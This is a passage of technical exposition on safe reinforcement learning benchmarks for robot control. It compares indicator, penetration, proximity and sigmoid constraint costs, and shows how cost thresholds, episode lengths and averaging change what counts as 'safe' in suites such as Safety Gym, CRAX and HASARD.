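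Combining signed values from several constraints into one cost requires weights, as it does for Safety Gym's costs when the indicator setting is off. An excess of 0.1 means 10 centimetres for the cart's position but nearly 6 degrees for the pole's angle. A flag avoids weights by treating all violations as equally serious, which is also a judgement, though a less visible one. Computing time is not much of a reason to prefer flags, because the cart-pole simulation ran about 22 times faster than real time with constraints and disturbances switched on, and 25 times faster without them.

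### Turning the signed value into a cost

A constrained reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number that it can add up over an episode. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by the same research group, relate this kind of constraint to stricter ones. A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every step, as in safe-control-gym's formula. A probabilistic constraint requires this only with a stated probability. Soft constraints merely encourage it, for example by limiting the expected total:

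E[Σ c(s_i, u_i)] ≤ d

The formula uses the same symbol c as the hard constraint, but putting the signed value into it would produce a poor safety rule, because the margin from safe steps would cancel out the excess from unsafe ones. The six signed values in the table add up to −0.12, which satisfies a threshold of zero despite two violations. A cart could offset a large overshoot by first spending time near the centre.

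To prevent this, a programmer can set all negative values to zero before adding, which produces the last column of the table. The result is a penetration cost, which totals 0.51 here, almost all of it from the 50-centimetre overshoot. Adding the flags instead gives an indicator cost, which totals 2, with both overshoots contributing equally. Either total can be zero only if no step violates the constraint, so a threshold of zero restores the hard constraint, apart from events of probability zero. But both costs discard the margin on the safe side, which would have shown the agent that it was approaching a violation.

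### The constraint-satisfaction experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested how constraint violations decline as a controller gathers more data on the cart-pole stabilisation task. They measured the fraction of time the system spent in violation. This measure is based on a binary flag, so it does not reflect the size of an overshoot.

The safe-control-gym paper compared four methods. Two were ordinary PPO and PPO with the safety layer, and the other two started with a model of the cart-pole. Gaussian process model predictive control (GP-MPC) plans several steps ahead under the constraints, using data to correct its model and leaving a wider margin where its predictions are uncertain. The fourth method used a control barrier function, which is positive inside a safe region and falls to zero at its edge. A filter changes the proposed input as little as possible to keep the function from falling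 too fast.

In the simplest version Brunke and colleagues give, the function's rate of decrease per second may not exceed its current value. If the function were the distance to the position bound, a cart with 0.1 metres left could approach at no more than 0.1 metres per second. A working filter for the cart would also have to account for velocity, because force changes velocity only gradually. The filter needs the remaining distance, which a flag could not provide.

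GP-MPC and the barrier method needed far less data than PPO with the safety layer to minimise violations. By the end of training, all three satisfied the constraints about equally well. Ordinary PPO also reduced its violations but didn't match GP-MPC or the barrier method. Yuan and colleagues plot the fractions without stating them in the text, so readers can mainly compare rank and learning speed. They do give figures for a related test of control accuracy, in which the reinforcement learning methods needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated data to match untrained GP-MPC. GP-MPC reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less, which Yuan and colleagues attribute largely to its reasonable initial model.

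Ordinary PPO probably improved because it is rewarded for keeping the cart near the centre and the pole upright, which also keeps both away from their bounds. A task that rewarded moving towards a bound would be a harder test.

In the other part of the experiment, the 2D quadrotor had to follow a path that went outside its constraints, so it could not both track the path perfectly and stay safe. Yuan and colleagues compared GP-MPC and PPO with the safety layer against a linear predictive controller whose model overestimated the quadrotor's physical parameters. Both learning methods had fewer violations than the linear controller. GP-MPC gave up some tracking accuracy to meet the constraints, while PPO with the safety layer struggled to balance the two.

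The results don't isolate the value of a signed margin. GP-MPC and the barrier method had both the constraint formulas and a model of the system, and either could explain their advantage. The two versions of PPO are easier to compare, but the safety layer also overrides actions while the system is running, which would help even if the policy had learned nothing about the constraints. The experiment didn't include a direct test, which would train the same algorithm once with signed values and once with flags. It also didn't include CPO or a Lagrangian method, the algorithms that the other suites produce their costs for.

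## Distance-based costs and the paths they favour

Before Safety Gym converts its hazard cost to 0 or 1, it is a penetration cost. With a weight of 1, and with h again as the distance to the hazard's centre and r as its radius, the formula is:

penetration cost = max(0, r − h)

A proximity cost begins before the robot reaches the edge, at some margin m outside it. In its simplest form:

proximity cost = max(0, r + m − h)

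A robot that never enters a hazard can still incur a proximity cost, but not a penetration cost. Both costs depend only on the robot's position, whereas the robot incurs an approach cost for each step that brings it closer to a hazard.

### Penetration costs in Safety Gym tasks

Some researchers use the penetration cost without the conversion. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) uses max(0, r − h) as the cost in Goal and Push tasks, where h is the distance to the closest hazard. The hazards had a radius of 0.15 or 0.30.

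*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) and *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) use the same formula for hazards and a cost of 1 for each step in which the robot touches a pillar. Both put hazards and pillars in separate environments, so no agent has to weigh a few centimetres of depth inside a hazard against a collision with a pillar.

A wider hazard takes longer to cross and, with this formula, also has a higher cost at its centre. At the same speed, a straight path through the centre of a hazard of radius 0.30 accumulates four times as much cost as one through a hazard of radius 0.15. Under an indicator cost, it accumulates only twice as much.

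### The forms in CRAX

CRAX, the suite that runs on graphics processors, uses several forms of cost. In the table, w is a weight that can differ from row to row.

| Task | Condition | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, Push | Robot touches a solid hazard | w per hazard |
| Goal, Push | Robot is inside a round hazard | w × (1 − h/r) per hazard |
| Goal, Push | Robot is inside a square hazard | w per hazard |
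| Circle | Robot is inside a hazard or outside the boundary | Hazard cost, plus w if outside |
| Velocity (default) | Speed v is above the limit | w |
| Velocity (option) | Speed v is above the limit | w × (v − limit) |
| Height | Centre of mass is above the limit | w × excess height / δ |
| Pathway | A foot is inside a hazard | w × (1 − h/r)² per hazard, plus a fixed cost for falling |
| Reach | Arm is over a hazard | w per hazard |
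| Lift | A restricted foot touches the floor | w per foot |

The cost for round hazards is zero until the robot crosses the edge, so it is a penetration cost, although Tomilin and colleagues call it a proximity cost. The rule divides by the radius, so the cost reaches w at the centre of any round hazard, large or small.

The default speed rule is an indicator cost like the one in Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues define as 1 when the speed exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The optional rule is a hinge cost, which stays at zero up to the limit and then rises linearly. The Height task, in which a humanoid must move forward under an imaginary low ceiling, uses a hinge with an extra scale δ. A humanoid 10 centimetres too tall incurs ten times the cost of one that is 1 centimetre too tall, so even a slight crouch lowers the cost.

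In Pathway, a two-legged walker has to place its feet between hazards on the ground. Only the deepest foot in each hazard counts, and the cost is proportional to the square of its relative depth. A foot a tenth of the way in costs 0.01 w per step, where w is the cost at the centre, so 100 steps there cost as much as one step at the centre. With a linear cost it would take ten steps, and with an indicator cost, one. Tomilin and colleagues point out that grazing a hazard incurs less cost than landing fully in it.

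The hardest Goal level has both round and square hazards. Clipping the edge of a round hazard incurs almost no cost, but clipping the corner of a square one incurs as much cost per step as driving through its middle. The cost of a small intrusion therefore depends on the hazard's shape, although nothing in the task indicates that square hazards are more dangerous.

### Crossing one hazard

A small calculation shows how these forms change the relative cost of different routes. It is pure geometry, not a training result. Suppose a robot crosses a circular hazard of radius 0.2 metres in a straight line, at an assumed 0.02 metres per step. Let b be the shortest distance between its path and the hazard's centre. The part of the path inside the hazard has length 2a, where:

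a = √(r² − b²)

A path through the centre has b = 0 and a 0.4-metre section inside. Crossing that section takes 20 steps, so an indicator cost totals 20. The average depth is 0.1, so the linear penetration cost totals 2.0.

If the path runs 0.15 metres from the centre, it is inside the hazard for about 0.265 metres, or 13.2 steps. (An actual run would have 13 or 14 steps inside, depending on where the steps fall.) The robot never gets more than 0.05 metres deep, and its average depth is about 0.032, so the penetration cost totals only 0.43. For any off-centre path, with v as the distance covered per step, the total is:

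(a r − b² ln((a + r) / b)) / v

The table also includes the squared form from Pathway with a weight of 1, applied here to the robot's position instead of a foot's.

| Distance of path from centre | Indicator | Linear penetration | Squared penetration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 2.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.10 | 17.3 | 1.07 | 2.08 |
| 0.15 | 13.2 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 0.19 | 6.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

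Under the indicator cost, the path at 0.15 accumulates about 34% less cost than the path through the centre. The reduction is about 79% under the linear penetration cost and 94% under the squared one. With a penetration cost, most of the reduction comes before the robot leaves the hazard, so the agent has a strong reason to move away from the centre but little reason to leave the hazard altogether.

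The two costs differ most at the edge of the hazard, where a path one millimetre inside incurs a cost of 2.0 under the indicator and about 0.001 under the linear penetration cost. Suppose a detour loses reward in proportion to the square of its sideways shift, which is roughly how the extra length of a slight detour grows. With an indicator cost, the best path then goes either through the centre or just outside the edge, because any path in between is worse than one of those two. With a linear penetration cost, the best path always cuts through part of the hazard. A larger Lagrange multiplier moves the path closer to the edge, but never outside the hazard.

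A trained agent may not find the best path, and there is little evidence about which routes agents take under each form. Tomilin and colleagues plot one episode of the hardest Circle task, in which a constrained agent stays inside the boundary and briefly grazes one hazard. This fits the calculation, but it is only one episode, with no matching run using an indicator cost. The threshold in CRAX also allows some cost in every episode, so an agent could graze a hazard under either form.

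### Speed and near misses

As with other per-step costs, crossing twice as fast halves the total. At 0.04 metres per step, the central crossing costs 10 under the indicator and 1.0 under the linear penetration cost, while the path passing 0.15 metres from the centre costs 6.6 and 0.21. A lower cost for faster crossings is reasonable if the hazard represents heat or radiation, where harm builds up with exposure. It is less suitable if the hazard represents a place where people might be standing, since a fast crossing is then probably worse than a slow one.

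Passing just outside the edge costs nothing under either form, whatever the robot's speed.

Zhao and colleagues used a penetration cost to score their agents, but they relied on a different signal to keep them out of hazards. Their safeguard overrides unsafe actions according to a safety index. In its simplest version, with d as the current distance, d_min as the smallest permitted distance and ḋ as the rate at which the distance is changing, the index is:

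d_min − d − k ḋ

The safeguard has to act when the index is above zero. ḋ is negative when the robot approaches an obstacle, so the index turns positive before the robot reaches the limit, and earlier if the robot approaches faster. For a simulated arm near a wall, Zhao and colleagues computed a k of 2.54. With that value, the index turns positive about 25 centimetres before the limit at a closing speed of 0.1 metres per second. In the Safety Gym tasks, PPO with a version of this safeguard had roughly 1% as many violations as ordinary PPO. The comparison is weak evidence about costs themselves, because the safeguard also had a learned model of the robot's motion and could change the robot's actions directly.

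### Costs that begin outside the edge

A proximity cost penalises near misses as well. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) replaces Safety Gym's indicator cost with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

cost = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 (0.2 − h)))

Here h is the distance to the nearest obstacle. If h is measured to the centre of a hazard of radius 0.2 metres, the cost is 0.88 at the centre, 0.50 at the edge, 0.27 at 10 centimetres beyond the edge and 0.05 at 30 centimetres beyond it, and it never reaches zero. The same work uses a curve of this shape to keep a simulated walker's centre of mass from sinking too low.

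In the crossing example, this cost totals about 21.3 through the centre and 16.0 along the path at 0.15. A path one centimetre outside the edge still totals 12.3, more than half as much as driving straight through. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its distance even outside the hazard, but moving from just inside the edge to just outside it reduces the cost very little. The cost also discourages some safe routes. If the edges of two such hazards are 30 centimetres apart, a robot that passes exactly between them incurs 0.18 at the narrowest point, although it enters neither hazard.

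Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020), in *SAMBA*, used a proximity cost with a very wide margin. In one of their tasks, an agent has to swing a pendulum up and balance it. They define angles between 20 and 30 degrees from upright as unsafe, but the cost begins 45 degrees outside this range on each side. They call the wider zone the hazard region. *Saute RL* (2022) writes the cost as a formula, with θ as the angle from upright in degrees:

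cost = 1 − |θ − 25| / 50 if −25 ≤ θ ≤ 75, and 0 otherwise

The cost is 0.9 at both edges of the unsafe range and 1 in the middle. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), which uses the same task, states that the cost is intended to force the pendulum to swing up from one side. The formula favours the side with negative angles. At a constant speed, a swing from 75 degrees up to 0 accumulates seven times as much cost as one from −25 degrees up to 0. An indicator cost on the unsafe range would favour the same side, because a swing through the negative angles would incur no cost.

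Because the margin is wide, a perfectly upright pendulum incurs a cost of 0.5 at every step, even though it is 20 degrees away from the unsafe range. The agent can reduce this cost to 0.3 by leaning the pendulum to −10 degrees, away from the unsafe side. Under the reward in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, this lean loses only about 0.002 per step, so with a Lagrangian method it would improve the agent's objective for any multiplier above roughly 0.01. The designers wanted to influence how the pendulum gets to the top, but the formula also penalises staying there. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues limited this effect in their own experiments by ending an episode once the pendulum was stable.

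They also counted the steps inside the unsafe region separately from the total cost, and the two measures do not always agree. In a harder task with a double pendulum on a cart, CPO's final policy spent about 1,100 of 10,000 test steps in the unsafe region, while a safety-constrained version of TRPO spent about 2,100. But CPO had the higher total cost, at about 5,000 against 2,700. The most likely explanation is that CPO's policy spent longer in the wide zone around the unsafe region. Which policy was safer depends on whether that zone represents real danger or is only there to guide the agent.

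In their third task, a robot arm reaches for a target and may be unable to avoid the cost. The centre of the unsafe region lies halfway between the arm's starting position and its goal along one axis. If the cost depends on position along that axis alone, the arm can lower its total cost only by crossing quickly or stopping short. SAMBA's method had by far the lowest safety costs on this task, close to zero in at least a quarter of its runs, but also the worst task score of the methods compared. Stopping short would produce this pattern, though Cowen-Rivers and colleagues do not report where the arm ended up.

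### Why a threshold belongs to one form of cost

Because the forms produce such different totals, the same cost threshold permits different behaviour under each. In the example, a threshold of 25 allows one central crossing per episode under the indicator cost, since a second would bring the total to 40. The same threshold allows twelve crossings under the linear penetration cost and three under the squared penetration cost.

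Rescaling the threshold doesn't solve this, because no single conversion factor preserves the limits on both central and off-centre crossings. For central crossings, the indicator total is ten times the linear penetration total, so a designer might lower the threshold from 25 to 2.5. At 0.15 metres from the centre, however, the ratio is about 31. The new threshold would allow five such crossings, whereas the indicator cost with its threshold of 25 allows one.

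The form of the cost can change what the threshold limits. In CRAX's Velocity task, the threshold limits the number of steps the robot spends above the speed limit under the default indicator cost, and the sum of its excess speeds under the optional hinge cost. With a weight of 1, a threshold of 25 allows 25 steps at any speed above the limit under the indicator cost. Under the hinge cost, it allows the robot to run 0.0125 metres per second too fast for an entire episode of 2,000 steps, the maximum length.

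With the sigmoid cost, a robot that stays 30 centimetres from the edge of the nearest hazard for 1,000 steps accumulates a cost of about 47, so it would exceed a threshold of 25 without coming close to a violation. *TRC* (2023), which uses a sigmoid cost on Safety Gym's Goal tasks, sets its limit at 0.025 and applies it to the worst outcomes instead of the average. Comparing that limit with the usual 25 does not show which agent has to be more careful.

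The scale of the cost also affects training. Dividing both the cost and the threshold by ten leaves the constraint mathematically the same. But in the plain Lagrangian update, the multiplier rises a tenth as fast, and each unit of it weighs a tenth as much against the reward, so the penalty builds up a hundred times more slowly unless the designer also changes the learning rate.

A threshold of zero is the exception because it forbids every violation under both an indicator cost and a penetration cost, as it did for the cart. Zhao and colleagues chose this threshold for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and neither algorithm reached zero violations. No policy could meet a threshold of zero under the sigmoid cost, and an agent could meet it under the pendulum's cost only by never holding the pendulum upright. CRAX applies a threshold of 25 to every form in its table.

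## What a cost threshold permits

With an indicator cost, a threshold limits the number of steps with violations. Safety Gym's usual limit of 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps allows violations on 2.5% of steps on average. An agent can reach this limit in one slow drive across a hazard or in 25 brief contacts with vases.

A cost limit of 25 allows a larger share of violating steps in a shorter episode. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, Gronauer set this limit for every agent in Run and Circle, although the agents' episodes last between 250 and 1,000 steps. The table shows his limits and the share of steps they allow if each violating step costs 1.

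| Task | Ball (250 steps) | Car (500 steps) | Drone (500 steps) | Ant (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run, Circle | 25 (10%) | 25 (5%) | 25 (5%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| Reach | 10 (4%) | 10 (2%) | 10 (2%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| Gather | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In Circle, the ball is allowed to spend four times as large a share of its time outside the zone as Ant. The Gather limit of about one bomb in five episodes doesn't depend on episode length.

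Gronauer reports final costs as multiples of these limits, but similar multiples can correspond to very different behaviour. The car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian had a final cost of 1.35 times the limit on Gather, which is one bomb too many every 14 episodes. The drone trained with the same algorithm had a final cost of 1.6 times the limit on Run, which is 15 steps too many in every episode.

CRAX applies its cost limit of 25 to episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps. If a violation costs 1 per step and only one occurs at a time, the limit allows violations on 12.5% of steps in Reach, 5% in Lift and 1.25% in Velocity. Because the robots act at different rates, Lift has the largest allowance when measured in time, at 1.25 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds in Reach and about 0.4 seconds in Velocity.

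### Reading the limit as a probability

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue for indicator costs because they make this kind of conversion possible. They wanted designers of video-game characters to be able to state how often a behaviour may occur, without tuning a reward. Let I be 1 at a step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is then:

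E[Σ γ^t I_t] = Z P, where Z = Σ γ^t

P is the probability that the behaviour occurs at a step drawn at random from the agent's experience, with early steps weighted more heavily if γ is below 1. Without discounting, Z is the number of steps, so a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps means P can be at most 0.025. With γ at 0.99 and a long episode, Z is about 100, and the same P corresponds to a limit of 2.5 on the discounted cost.

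A designer can therefore choose P and calculate the limit from it. Other costs have no such natural scale. Roy and colleagues point to an earlier study whose researchers had to train PPO without a constraint to find typical costs before they could choose their limits.

A designer can also use an indicator cost to require a behaviour by replacing the indicator I with 1 − I. If a character should look at a marker at least 90% of the time, the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which it looks away and limits those steps to 10% of the total.

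Roy and colleagues tested the idea on navigation tasks with up to five such rules, using a Lagrangian method. Agents given one rule at a time kept to the stated rate and still learned to reach their goal, but agents given all five obeyed the rules and failed at the task. They managed both after Roy and colleagues added a constraint requiring them to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The designers had to change the training method this way, though they didn't have to tune the limits.

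The interpretation holds only if the constraint binds and training finds a feasible policy. For the first 7.5 million steps of one test, Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. Under the ordinary Lagrangian method, the multiplier kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. A version that kept the sum of the multipliers below 1 remained stable.

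P is the share of steps with a violation, so it doesn't determine how many episodes contain one. If P is 2.5%, anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of 1,000-step episodes could contain a violation, depending on how the violations cluster.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that three policies each run for 40 episodes of 1,000 steps, with an indicator cost. All three exactly meet a limit of 25.

| Violations | Average total | Episodes with a violation | Average of the worst four episodes |
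|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | 100% | 25 |
| 100 in every fourth episode | 25 | 25% | 100 |
| 1,000 in one episode | 25 | 2.5% | 250 |

The last policy is safe for 39 episodes and then violates the constraint throughout the next one. In general, if the average total cost per episode is 25, up to a quarter of episodes can have a total cost of 100, and up to one in 40 can have a total cost of 1,000.

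Limits on the probability of a high total cost or on the worst outcomes would distinguish these policies, but Ray and colleagues used neither in their experiments. Allowing at most 1% of episodes to reach a total cost of 500 would rule out only the last policy. Limiting the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to 50 would rule out the last two.

On the easiest level of CRAX's Velocity task, a humanoid trained with unconstrained PPO accumulated an average cost of 1,153 per episode. If a controller used that policy in one episode out of 47 and stood still in the others, its average cost would be about 24.5, low enough to count as safe.

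If each violating step does the same small amount of damage, such as wear on a floor, the average cost captures everything important and is easy to estimate. But it can be badly misleading if a long violation is much worse than many short ones.

Rare bad episodes are also easy to miss in testing. A policy that violates the rule throughout one episode in 25 and never otherwise has an expected cost of 40, well above the limit of 25. But a test of 128 episodes, the number CRAX uses, would contain three or fewer bad episodes about 24% of the time, and the policy would then pass.

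Researchers usually also average the cost over several training runs. If nine runs have a cost of 19 and one has a cost of 75, the average is 24.6. With a threshold of 25, a results table can therefore list the method as safe even though one of its ten policies incurred three times the permitted cost.

### Safety Gym's early results at a limit of 25

Ray and colleagues used the limit of 25 in all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments. The averages in the first section combine three robots whose results differ greatly. The table gives results as rounded percentages of PPO's results on the same robot. Excess cost is the final cost above 25.

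| Robot | Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 35% | 5% | 28% |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 57% | 1% | 27% |
| Point | CPO | 101% | 35% | 51% |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 37% | 0% | 24% |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 37% | 2% | 24% |
| Car | CPO | 79% | 36% | 55% |
| Doggo | PPO-Lagrangian | 0% | 2% | 22% |
| Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5% | 2% | 28% |
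| Doggo | CPO | 55% | 107% | 88% |

Point is the simplest robot, with one motor for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards, whereas Doggo has to learn to walk. On Doggo, the two Lagrangian agents kept their costs close to the limit but earned almost no return, while CPO earned about half of PPO's return and exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did.

A cost threshold permits a robot to barely move, as the Lagrangian agents did, since it will then rarely reach a hazard. Only the reward encourages the robot to attempt the task, and a large Lagrange multiplier can make the cost penalty outweigh the reward before the robot has learned to walk. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with Doggo, so the robot itself was not too difficult to control. Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms they tested had trouble learning to walk safely.

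The same limit, which allows an agent to violate a rule on 2.5% of steps, was also harder to meet in denser scenes, where agents had to give up more return. From level 1 to level 2, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 35% to 13% of unconstrained PPO's, TRPO-Lagrangian's from 51% to 15%, and CPO's from 95% to 62%.

These results are from 2019 and used hand-tuned settings and three training runs per environment. CRAX later reported that, on its easiest tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a final score extended about 40% either side of the average with three runs and 22% with five. Averaging over six environments per robot reduces the uncertainty. The table is still a weak basis for ranking the two Lagrangian methods, but the failure with Doggo is too large to be due to chance.

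### One hit or twenty-five

The threshold can also be much more lenient than the word "safe" suggests. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue in *ROSARL* that constrained methods can still violate their constraints unacceptably often because researchers usually choose large thresholds.

One study trained TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on Safety Gym's Goal level 1 with the Point robot, giving the two constrained methods the usual cost limit of 25. It plotted sample paths and classed a path as a failure if it hit a hazard at all or took more than 1,000 steps to reach the goal. A policy can fail every episode by this standard and still meet the limit, because one violating step per episode uses only 1 of the 25 permitted.

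Both standards are legitimate. A limit of 25 suits a robot that may occasionally drive over a flower bed, while the stricter standard suits one that must not drive off a ledge.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also made a harder version of the task, in which touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They again tried a limit of 25. But with an indicator cost, an episode that ends at the first violation has a total cost of at most 1, so a limit of 25 constrains nothing, and a Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero would stay there. The expected total cost in this version is the probability of hitting a hazard, so a designer who accepts failure in 5% of episodes should set the limit to 0.05.

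The main comparison used a cost limit of 0, which worked best for the constrained methods. Even then, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO behaved much like unconstrained TRPO, earning high returns on short, risky paths and often hitting a hazard. The limit of 25 is therefore only part of the problem, since these agents didn't meet a limit of 0 either.

### Where the limit does not bind

In CRAX, a cost limit of 25 sometimes has no effect on which policy is best. Tomilin and colleagues note that unconstrained PPO stays within the limit in two tasks on Level 1, the easiest level. Its average cost is 20.2 in Height and 15.0 in Pathway. Their results show that PPO also stays within the limit in Pathway on Level 2, with an average cost of 21.8.

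PPO, which ignores safety, even had the highest safe reward in two of these three cases, so a results table would list its policy as the best safe one. That ranking is correct under the stated rule, but it doesn't show how well PPO handles constraints. Training one unconstrained agent is enough to detect the problem.

Readers can't easily tell from a task's description whether a limit will bind. In Level 1 of Velocity, the best safe humanoid policy earned 45% of PPO's reward, even though the speed limit equals the speed that an unconstrained humanoid reaches. A runner's speed varies within each stride, and PPO's average cost implies that its humanoid exceeded the limit on more than half the steps of a full episode. The cost threshold allows this on only 1.25% of steps, so a safe humanoid has to run slowly enough to keep nearly all its peaks in speed below the limit.

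### Agents that leave the allowance unused

When the threshold binds, trained agents often incur costs close to it. On Level 1 of CRAX's Goal task, five constrained methods finished with costs between 24.8 and 25.2. The objective encourages this, since an agent gains nothing by staying further below the limit.

On Level 1, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was between 17.6 and 25.3 in the four tasks whose robots cannot fall over, and between 6.4 and 16.6 in the four where a fall ends the episode.

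The way CRAX updates its multipliers probably explains some of this. It compares the average cost per step with d/T, where T is the full length of an episode. Suppose d is 25 and a humanoid falls after 200 of 1,000 steps with a total cost of 6. Its cost per step is 0.03, above the permitted 0.025, so the multiplier rises even though the total is far below 25. When episodes end early, the agent is in effect training under a stricter limit than the one in the results table.

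Height on Level 1 fits this explanation. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier starts at zero, and its average episode cost never exceeded 25 during training. If the multiplier had depended on episode totals, it would have stayed near zero, and the agent would have trained much like PPO. Instead, PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793 with a cost of 6.4, while PPO earned 5,230 with a cost of 20.2. Differences between training runs may account for part of the gap.

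A low total cost can also be a sign of failure. FOCOPS, a constrained method that keeps each policy update small, had almost the same cost on all three levels of Pathway (6.2, 6.8 and 6.3), even though the hazards get closer together with each level. Its reward was at most about a tenth of PPO's. The task has a fixed cost for falling, so most likely the walker usually fell before it reached many hazards.

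Some agents are more cautious than the cost limit requires. On the hardest level of Pathway, Tomilin and colleagues also trained constrained agents that started from a PPO policy instead of from scratch. These agents used more of the permitted cost and earned more reward, so the usual training had missed better policies that were still within the limit. Starting from a PPO policy failed in Reach, where all the methods except FOCOPS then exceeded the limit.

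An agent can also perform best while leaving most of the allowance unused. PPOSauté adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observations. On Level 1 of Reach, it earned a reward of 177 with a cost of 6.2, whereas PPO-Lagrangian earned 100 with a cost of 23.9. PPO-Lagrangian's policy was therefore not the best one that the limit allowed.

### Moving the limit

Changing a threshold and training again shows its effect more directly. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in every CRAX task with thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. The agents adjusted their costs to each threshold, and stricter thresholds led to lower rewards. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

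There is a mathematical reason to expect this asymmetry. Let V(d) be the highest return possible under a limit of d. A controller could toss a coin before each episode and use the best policy for a limit of 15 or the best policy for a limit of 35. Its expected cost would be at most 25, and its expected return would be the average of the two. The best policy for a limit of 25 must do at least as well:

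V(25) ≥ ½ V(15) + ½ V(35)

Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 therefore loses at least as much return as raising it from 25 to 35 gains. This holds for any task and any cost if the controller may randomise in this way and training finds the best policies. Trained agents can deviate from this rule, but PPO-Lagrangian's results are consistent with it.

The effects of raising and lowering the cost limit differ most where the limit stops binding. In Height on Level 1, PPO's cost of 20.2 is already below the limit of 25, so raising the limit to 35 cannot improve the best policy, but lowering it to 15 rules out PPO's policy.

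Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) ran a similar test on HASARD, a suite of six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only first-person images. Costs increase with the severity of the harm, such as how far the agent falls or how many bystanders it injures. PPO-Lagrangian again followed each new limit closely, and stricter limits again reduced the reward. In some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in the limit.

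Both tests used PPO-Lagrangian, which is unusually good at tracking a limit, so other methods might respond less reliably. The tests also measured only total cost and reward. An agent with a lower limit might stay further from hazards, cross fewer of them or cross them faster, any of which would reduce total cost.

### Rankings at a single limit

In CRAX, a policy counts as safe if its average cost is below 25. The table summarises results for all 24 combinations of task and difficulty. The last column shows the results with the limit relaxed to 28, using the costs that Tomilin and colleagues report.

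| Method | Highest safe reward | Cost below 25 | Cost up to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 | 22 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 | 23 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 | 21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 | 24 |
| PPO | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with the modified update | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 12 | 12 |

P3O raises a penalty coefficient while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. CRPO has no multiplier and instead improves reward when the agent is within the limit and reduces cost when it is not. Stooke and colleagues modified the multiplier update to damp swings in cost.

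The algorithms rank differently by reward and by safety, although FOCOPS comes second in both. P3O had the highest safe reward most often, but it met the limit less often than either version of PPO-Lagrangian. It also violated the limit most during training in seven of the eight Level 1 tasks. In Velocity, its average excess across all of training was larger than the limit itself.

Raising the limit slightly removes much of the difference in safety between methods. CRPO goes from 14 safe results to 21, and both versions of PPO-Lagrangian reach 24. The methods whose totals stay at three, six and twelve exceed the limit by much more. A count of safe policies gives a cost of 25.1 the same weight as a cost of 1,153.

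The strict cut-off also affects which algorithm ranks first on reward. On Level 1 of Goal, FOCOPS earned 37.2 with a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 with a cost of 24.9. PPO-Lagrangian therefore has the highest safe reward, although the costs differ by only about one violation every five episodes if each violation costs 1. A benchmark needs a cut-off, but readers should check the costs before relying on the ranking.

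Ordinary training settings may matter even more. Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clipping parameter, which limits the size of PPO's updates, from 0.3 to 0.1 on Level 1 of Push, and the rewards of P3O and the two versions of PPO-Lagrangian rose from 25–34 to about 81. Their costs stayed within about 1 of the limit. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this parameter, earned about 50 in the same test, so it fell from first of the four methods to last. The threshold fixed how much cost the agents incurred but had little influence on their rewards.

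On HASARD, the best method was instead PPO-Lagrangian with the modified update, which consistently met the limits and usually earned more reward than the other methods that met them. Differences in the tasks, the camera input and the tuning could all have contributed to this change in ranking.

### Fixed penalties instead of a limit

The same fixed penalty weight can be too small in one task and too large in another, depending on how much reward each violation brings.

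HASARD's cost limit appears to be about 50 in Armament Burden and 5 in the other two tasks below, judging by the costs of the methods that track the limits.

| Task and level | Fixed penalty: reward | Fixed penalty: cost | Modified Lagrangian: reward | Modified Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden 1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 49.8 |
| Collateral Damage 1 | 68.7 | 24.0 | 43.3 | 5.0 |
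| Remedy Rush 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 13.5 | 5.1 |

In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons back to its starting point and incurs a cost when it overloads itself. With the fixed penalty, it overloaded itself very little but collected less. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at distant enemies with bystanders nearby. The penalty was too weak there, and the agent harmed bystanders at almost five times the permitted rate. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items scattered among harmful ones, and with the penalty it learned to collect almost nothing.

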